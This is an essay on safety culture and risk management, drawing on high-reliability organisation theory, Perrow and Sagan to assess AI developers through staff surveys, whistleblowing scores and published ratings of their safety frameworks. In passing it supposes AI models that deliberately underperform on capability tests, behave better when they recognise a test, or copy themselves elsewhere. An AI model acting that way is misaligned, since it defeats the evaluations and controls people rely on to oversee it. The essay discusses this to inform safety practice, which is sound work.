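In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. They called these *high-reliability organisations*, and their examples were aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. These organisations trained constantly, kept backups, and encouraged people to report their own mistakes. On the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked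 it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the sailor at a formal ceremony.

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that good management could not make every system safe. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after Three Mile Island, describes two dangerous properties. *Complexity* means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and *tight coupling* means that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. A system with both properties needs operators who are free to improvise, because it is complex, but also central control and rehearsed responses, because it is tightly coupled. Perrow argued that an organisation cannot fully meet both needs, and that adding safeguards makes a system more complex. He concluded that serious accidents in such a system may be rare but are bound to happen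 eventually, and he thought society should abandon nuclear power for this reason.

The Berkeley researchers had evidence against the central step in this argument. Aircraft carrier crews obeyed rank during routine work, but when operations became intense, they deferred to whoever knew most about the problem. A well-trained organisation could apparently switch between the two kinds of control.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the records of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that seemed to favour the Berkeley researchers, since no accidental nuclear war had happened. He found many more near misses than the public knew about. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin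 turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

The crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 also supported Perrow's warning about safeguards. The bomber was carrying four hydrogen bombs, and it was there partly so that its crew could check whether Thule's early-warning radar was still standing if contact with the base was lost. If the bomber had hit the base, it could have cut off the radar and made the accident look like the start of a Soviet attack.

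Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, partly because military organisations had often hidden or explained away their near misses instead of learning from them. The record can also be read more hopefully, since people or backups stopped every one of these events from becoming a nuclear war. La Porte also objected that his group had described how some organisations achieve reliability, and had never promised that they could do so indefinitely. Neither theory predicts an accident rate, so both are hard to refute.

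AI development already has the complexity Perrow described, since nobody at OpenAI intended a software service to become a message board for agents. The coupling is looser than in a reactor, at least for now, because stopping a training run creates no new danger, whereas a reactor's fuel stays hot after a shutdown. The UK AI Security Institute needed only about an hour to end its runs. While stopping remains that easy, it matters a great deal whether staff are willing to do it. Their willingness would matter less if agents could do serious damage within minutes or copy themselves elsewhere.

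### What a staff survey can measure

The usual way to measure safety culture is to survey the staff. In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar published a questionnaire he had used in 20 Israeli factories, and researchers have since developed many others. The questionnaires ask staff how much they agree with statements about, for example, whether managers would delay work to fix a hazard. The answers measure *safety climate*, the staff's current view of how much priority safety gets. This is narrower than culture, but much easier to compare between organisations.

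Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, give a fair idea of how useful these surveys are. One, by Christian and colleagues in 2009, found a correlation of about −0.39 between a work group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries, but only about −0.14 for individuals' perceptions of the climate. A correlation of −1 would mean that a better climate always went with fewer injuries, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

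Some of the relationship between poor safety survey scores and injuries may arise because people who have just seen a colleague hurt will probably think less of their employer's safety. In 2010, Beus and colleagues examined the two directions separately. An organisation's safety climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of about −0.24, while injuries predicted the later climate slightly better, at about −0.29. If workplaces are divided into a better and a worse half by survey score, and both measures follow a normal distribution, a correlation of −0.24 means that about 58% of the worse half would have more injuries than the typical workplace, compared with 42% of the better half. That is useful for directing attention, but much too weak to certify one company as safe. Beus and colleagues also found that the most reliable predictor was whether staff thought management was committed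 to safety.

Most of these studies counted injuries at work, such as falls and cuts, which have different causes from a meltdown or an escaped AI model. Managers at BP's Texas City oil refinery relied heavily on personal injury rates, which were improving. But when consultants surveyed more than 1,000 workers there in late 2004, they found an exceptional fear of a catastrophic accident. In March 2005, an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people. The workers had recognized a danger that the injury rates did not reflect, though one case cannot establish how often surveys give such a warning.

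### Whether AI staff can speak up

The Future of Life Institute considers it best practice for AI companies to survey their staff anonymously, and wants at least 70% to agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". It lists no such survey for any of the nine companies it assessed in July 2026. There appears to be no public survey that uses an established safety-culture questionnaire with staff at any frontier AI developer. Outsiders therefore lack the most direct evidence of safety culture and have to rely on weaker kinds.

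Whistleblowing policies are the easiest to examine. The Institute scored them from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, using public documents and the companies' own answers. The four highest-scoring companies were:

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to report, and who can use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| How the company investigates | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
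| Checking that the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

The other five companies scored 1.0 or less. The Institute gave no points where it had no information, so a company that has protections can score low if it keeps them secret. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a full policy.

These scores measure what companies promise. Some of the promises are also legal duties. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The row on checking whether the reporting system works comes closest to measuring culture, and it has the lowest scores. Meta's score of 2 comes entirely from training its staff. None of the nine companies earned a point for tracking how reports turn out or for watching for retaliation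 after an investigation ends. Siemens and Volkswagen publish yearly figures on their whistleblowing systems, so AI companies could too.

Contracts can discourage staff from speaking up even when company policy encourages it. In May 2024 it became public that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements. Anthropic publicly gave up such clauses in its severance agreements that July. Meta still enforces one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her book is not mainly about AI safety, but her case may also discourage Meta's AI researchers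 from speaking up.

Individual disputes are harder to interpret. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned feature for erotic content, accusing the executive of sexual discrimination. A Google DeepMind engineer claims that the company dismissed him for protesting against its military work, but Google denies the claim. A British judge rejected all the claims of a Google sales employee who said she was mistreated for reporting a manager. These allegations justify further questions but do not establish a pattern.

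A lack of complaints is hard to interpret too. The Institute knows of no publicly reported case of retaliation against a whistleblower at Anthropic between mid-2025 and its latest report. This may be because Anthropic handles concerns well or because people do not voice them. At the end of the call on 27 January 1986, NASA's managers took silence for agreement.

### What staff have said

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. The next month, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop punishing staff for criticism about risks, and to let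 them report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both within the company and in wider society.

These statements are better evidence of culture than a written policy, because they describe what it was like to work there. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and Leike joined a competitor, Anthropic, after he resigned. Those who stay often own valuable shares, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. An anonymous survey would reach people who neither resign nor sign letters.

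### People and computing power

A company's spending on safety is harder to fake than a statement of values. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Any such count depends on who qualifies. For example, an engineer who builds a monitoring system may belong to a security team rather than a safety team.

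The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies how many of their technical staff work mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Anthropic described its teams as consistent with its origin as a safety research lab.

Computing power is also scarce, and researchers need it for experiments. In 2023 OpenAI promised the team Leike helped lead a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but when he left, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. OpenAI has since agreed to use a substantial amount of computing power to monitor its models, but only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

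### Conduct under deadline

A company's priorities are easiest to see when safety work conflicts with a launch date. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed a new set of safety tests for its model GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date that May, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. This evidence covers only one launch and comes mostly from anonymous sources.

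The incidents of 2026 partly fit Vaughan's account of NASA. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute both kept using practices that had seemed acceptable for weaker models, which didn't require anyone to break a rule. In July, OpenAI's staff also fixed the known weaknesses and restarted the tests, much as NASA's engineers repaired each new fault and flew again. But NASA's standard slipped over several years and many reviews, while OpenAI's warnings came within about two months, and different teams saw different parts of the problem.

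OpenAI's pause on Astra in August is evidence of a better safety culture, because the company did not require proof of danger before pausing. Roger Boisjoly had expected the same rule to apply on the night before the Challenger launch. Anthropic also followed this rule when it adopted precautionary safeguards for biology, and its disclosure of the false police tip is the kind of openness the IAEA's advisers were looking for.

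OpenAI's pause came after a public embarrassment, when caution was easier to defend inside the company. A stronger sign of its safety culture would be a delay that an engineer requested when there had been no recent accident and a competitor was about to launch. Companies rarely announce such delays, but they could publish how often staff ask to stop a test or postpone a release, how often managers agree, and what later happens to the people who asked.

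## How AI developers score against established practice, and whether the comparison is fair

Several groups have tried to judge AI developers' risk management as a whole instead of one practice at a time. They compare the companies at least partly with older, more heavily regulated industries, and the companies do badly. How much this matters depends on whether the practices of reactor operators and aircraft makers are a reasonable standard for companies that build language models.

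### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, which led the work on estimating AI-assisted cyberattacks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) marked twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological weapons. Companies score between 0% and 100% on each criterion. A score of 10% means the company barely mentions the subject, 25% means it gives limited information, and 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps.

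Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%, so the typical framework falls between barely mentioning what the criteria require and partly addressing it. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a hypothetical company matching the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the assessment | Median | Best company | A company that copied every best answer |
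|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Total | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column helps explain the low marks. In governance, a company could reach 75% by copying promises its competitors have already made, so most companies have not adopted available practices. In risk analysis, copying every competitor would yield only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for this part may not exist yet. That is probably true of measuring risk, but some of the missing items need no new method. For example, almost no company describes seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept.

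Some of the lowest scores were for the most basic steps. Nine companies scored 0% for having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored no more than 10%. OpenAI promised a team for this work in its first framework, but not in its current one. Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance. xAI specifies a level of harm from misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but no company, including xAI, states what probability of such harm it would accept. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% for internal audit, and all twelve scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside testers publish.

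Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both made some commitments vaguer. xAI often changed what it "would" do to what it "may" do. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and removed the example of a doubled rate of progress from its threshold for automated AI research. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its pledge to pause.

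The scores measure what companies write, which can differ from what they do. xAI earned 75% for its promises to disclose risks, but despite a commitment to share test results, it had released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A careful company that publishes little would score too low. The criteria also give a company credit for having a threshold, even one far too high to be useful.

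Marking involves judgement too, although Stelling and colleagues publish their reasons for all 780 marks. The ranking at the top depends on their choice to count each of the four parts as a quarter of the total. If governance counted for less than about 19%, and the other parts shared the rest equally, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic.

SaferAI also helped to write one of the frameworks it marked, G42's, which came third with 24%. G42 scored 90% for having a management committee on risk, while the next best company scored 25%. SaferAI's advice may therefore have raised both G42's score and the imaginary company's. The study leaves out companies without a framework, which favours the industry. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that promised a framework at the Seoul summit and had not published one. If each of them counted as zero, the median would fall from 18% to 13.5%.

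These marks apply to the 2025 frameworks, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had a stronger pledge to pause than the current version but no Risk Reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also revised their frameworks, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### Grades from seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, which range from tests for dangerous abilities to harm that products have already caused. The Institute's staff gathered evidence and sent every company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades.

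No company did better than C+ overall. OpenAI missed that grade by 0.02 points on a scale that runs to 4.3.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, total | Future of Life Institute, frameworks | Future of Life Institute, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | D− | D− |
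| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

Among the five companies in both studies, Anthropic comes first, OpenAI second and xAI last each time. Only the order of Google DeepMind and Meta differs. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead because Meta's framework describes threats and monitoring after release in more detail, while Google's relies more on words such as "may". The Institute's reviewers put Google ahead. They could also credit Google for work outside its framework, such as technical safety research and its method of marking AI-generated content, but they preferred Google even on frameworks alone, partly because Google links its protections against theft to a published scale of security levels.

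A framework can earn 34% in one study and B− in the other without having improved, because the studies grade differently. SaferAI compared each document with a checklist that no company comes close to meeting. The Institute also asked its reviewers to apply absolute standards, but an expert who grades a whole area can give more credit for a good overall approach.

Both studies found few numerical thresholds, weak independent oversight, and rules that let a company relax its safeguards if competitors are less careful. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* likewise found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk a model adds to the risk from competitors' models.

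In its index, the Future of Life Institute gave its lowest grades for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The best grade in that category was D+, which is consistent with SaferAI's low marks for safeguards against loss of control. The institute also found that no company had run a controlled trial of whether the flagship model under review helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after its staff had begun using the model widely.

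The Institute's choice of indicators partly reflects its own aims. A company gets credit for answering the Institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could manage its risks well without doing either. But these are only two of 37 indicators, and they cannot explain why four of the nine companies have no published framework.

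### What a standards expert would find missing

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from the University of Oxford, compares international standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. It goes through the usual steps of risk management but does not give scores. The standards include ISO 31000, Guide 51 and a standard for medical devices.

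The frameworks tended not to define risk or explain why a company had chosen its thresholds. Because they relied on capability thresholds, they also didn't link test results to the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether thresholds with the same label in different areas, such as biology and cybersecurity, represent the same level of risk. Without that information, a company can't easily tell which danger it should spend more on reducing.

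Another gap concerns the reuse of evidence. A medical device manufacturer may rely on the risk analysis of a similar device, but must first study systematically how the differences between the two could affect the chance of a hazardous situation. AI developers also use earlier or comparable models to decide how much testing a new one needs, but the Oxford team found it unclear whether developers examine the differences in the same way.

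In several respects the frameworks were ahead of the standards. Anthropic and Microsoft described a quick first test, followed by a deeper one if there were warning signs, which saves effort when a company has many dangers to check. To measure what people could probably do with a model, Google's testers gave it extra tools. Some frameworks provided for outsiders to attack the safeguards, which general standards rarely mention. Developers can also revise a framework within months, whereas ISO reviews its standards every five years. ISO also wrote most of its AI guidance with narrower systems in mind.

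SaferAI contributed to all three assessments. Its staff wrote the first and co-wrote the Oxford comparison, and it supplied the Institute with indicators and evidence on safety frameworks. The assessments' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be. Still, anyone can easily check the main omissions by searching a framework for a numerical limit or an internal auditor.

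### Why the standard may not suit AI

AI developers have no record of catastrophes to count and cannot fully explain how a model produces its answers, so they could not show that they had met a limit like aviation's. Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from AI could be global or irreversible, so developers may also be unable to learn from accidents as older industries did.

The system a developer should analyse is also hard to define. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and another company may retrain it and build it into a third company's product. Ziosi and colleagues note in their 2026 paper on open problems that there is no standard way to list such dependencies or divide responsibility for them. A hazard can therefore arise between companies that have each analysed only their own part.

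AI developers also face people who search for weak points, and models that may behave better when they recognise a test. US nuclear plants must also defend themselves against armed attackers, and their regulator tests them with mock attacks. But a nuclear plant changes little between exercises, whereas a developer may replace its model within months.

Another reason for leniency is that AI safety frameworks are new, the first having appeared in 2023. US companies had been running commercial nuclear reactors for more than twenty years before they founded a body in 1979 to share lessons from incidents, and the regulator adopted its numerical safety goals only in 1986. AI developers might compare quite well with the nuclear industry in its third year. But they can read about methods that the engineers of the 1950s mostly had to work out for themselves, or hire people who have used them.

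### Wider margins for less knowledge

Collman, Rogero and Brewer accept that AI is poorly understood but draw the opposite conclusion. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, but it gives only the three writers' own views. They compare a developer to someone walking into a minefield, who has to avoid the mines a detector can find, improve the detector, and allow for the mines it still misses. In their view, developers' frameworks in early 2025 showed an attempt at the first task, less work on the second, and almost none on the third.

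Collman and colleagues argue that mature industries assume they have missed something. Oil companies, for example, distinguish risks they have formally documented from those they did not expect, and investigate near misses to move risks onto the documented list. Nuclear plants have enough independent protection to recover even from several unforeseen failures. An AI developer with less knowledge should therefore estimate how likely it is to overlook a dangerous ability, how often its tests miss one and how often its safeguards fail. If the estimates are very uncertain, the company should decide cautiously or stop.

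A company that knows less about its models' abilities needs a larger safety margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 80% of a set of tasks. The company tests its models every six months, and scores have risen by as much as 20 points between tests. After a release, users often find ways to get another 10 points out of a model. The company therefore needs safeguards in place at about 50%, because a model at that level could reach 80% before the next test. If it tested every three months and scores rose by no more than 10 points in that time, it could wait until 60%.

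The drawback is that users of many harmless models would face restrictions. Such a margin also works only if the company can put an upper bound on its error. A model that deliberately fails a test might score 30% when it could have scored 90%, and no reasonable margin covers that gap. The company would then have to assume that the model has the dangerous ability and design its safeguards accordingly, much as the Los Alamos physicists assumed that nitrogen was more reactive than it could plausibly be.

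Collman and colleagues go further than this argument requires. They think disaster is the most likely result if anyone creates superintelligence with our present understanding, and they expect an honest estimate of the total risk would show that continuing is reckless. Someone who considers catastrophe much less likely could accept their reasoning about margins and still decide to continue. They also reviewed versions of the frameworks that the companies have since replaced. Anthropic's Risk Reports now address some of their questions, but mostly in words such as "low" and "unlikely" rather than numbers.

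Many of the missing practices don't depend on understanding the technology. A company can appoint an internal auditor, separate the person who assesses a risk from the person who wants to launch, and state how much risk it is willing to accept. Ziosi and colleagues list ten open problems in the planning stage of AI risk management, where a company sets its scope, objectives and criteria. They attribute five to poor implementation, five to a poor fit with established methods, and none to a lack of scientific agreement. This may not hold for later stages, such as estimating a risk or controlling a model, which rely more on measurement.

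Safeguards against loss of control are the clearest case in which gaps in the science hold developers back. A score of 6% there partly reflects the state of the whole field, and it would be unfair to blame one company for not using a method that nobody has invented. But the lack of a method does not reduce the danger. Aircraft regulators would not certify a new type of wing merely because its designer had done everything that current knowledge allowed.

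### Which nuclear lessons depend on uranium

People who reject comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are often thinking of international control rather than power plant management. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them by the problem they address. Readers can use her review to separate the lessons that depend on a physical material from those that require only an organisation and a regulator.

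| Nuclear practice | What makes it work | How far AI has the same feature |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors account for uranium and plutonium | The material is physical, scarce and radioactive | Software is none of these. Advanced chips are physical and come from few suppliers, but do not give off radiation |
| Countries verify arms treaties | Inspectors can count weapons and tell them from civilian equipment | The same model can have civilian and military uses |
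| An operator must show that its plant is safe | A regulator has legal power and enough expertise | Governments could create both |
| Operators report and investigate incidents | The industry agrees in advance on what to report | Developers and governments could agree on this |
| The operator pays for an accident, often up to a limit and with insurance | The law makes one company responsible | It is easy to name the developer, but harder to assign blame after others have altered the model |

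Some researchers propose controlling chips the way governments control nuclear material. This approach has promise because training a leading model requires a great many advanced chips. But a stolen or published model can spread without further training, and Hatz reports that this has no direct nuclear parallel. An international inspectorate for AI would also face difficulties because private companies lead the work, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, and because countries do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima.

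The works on domestic safety regulation are more optimistic. They recommend that developers build a strong safety culture, set risk limits in advance, demonstrate that they stay within them and report incidents, with a well-staffed public body checking that they do. None of these practices is specific to nuclear technology. The optimism calls for some caution, because Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear field, and recommending a practice doesn't show that it would work in AI development. Stronger evidence that such practices can transfer is that aviation and nuclear power both use them, despite being very different fields.

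Nuclear history can also serve as a warning. Hatz cites Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concludes that an AI project with equally strict security would still leak its main ideas, and that its rivals would stay close behind. A developer that plans to do most of its safety work at the last moment, while it is ahead, may therefore have much less time than it expects.
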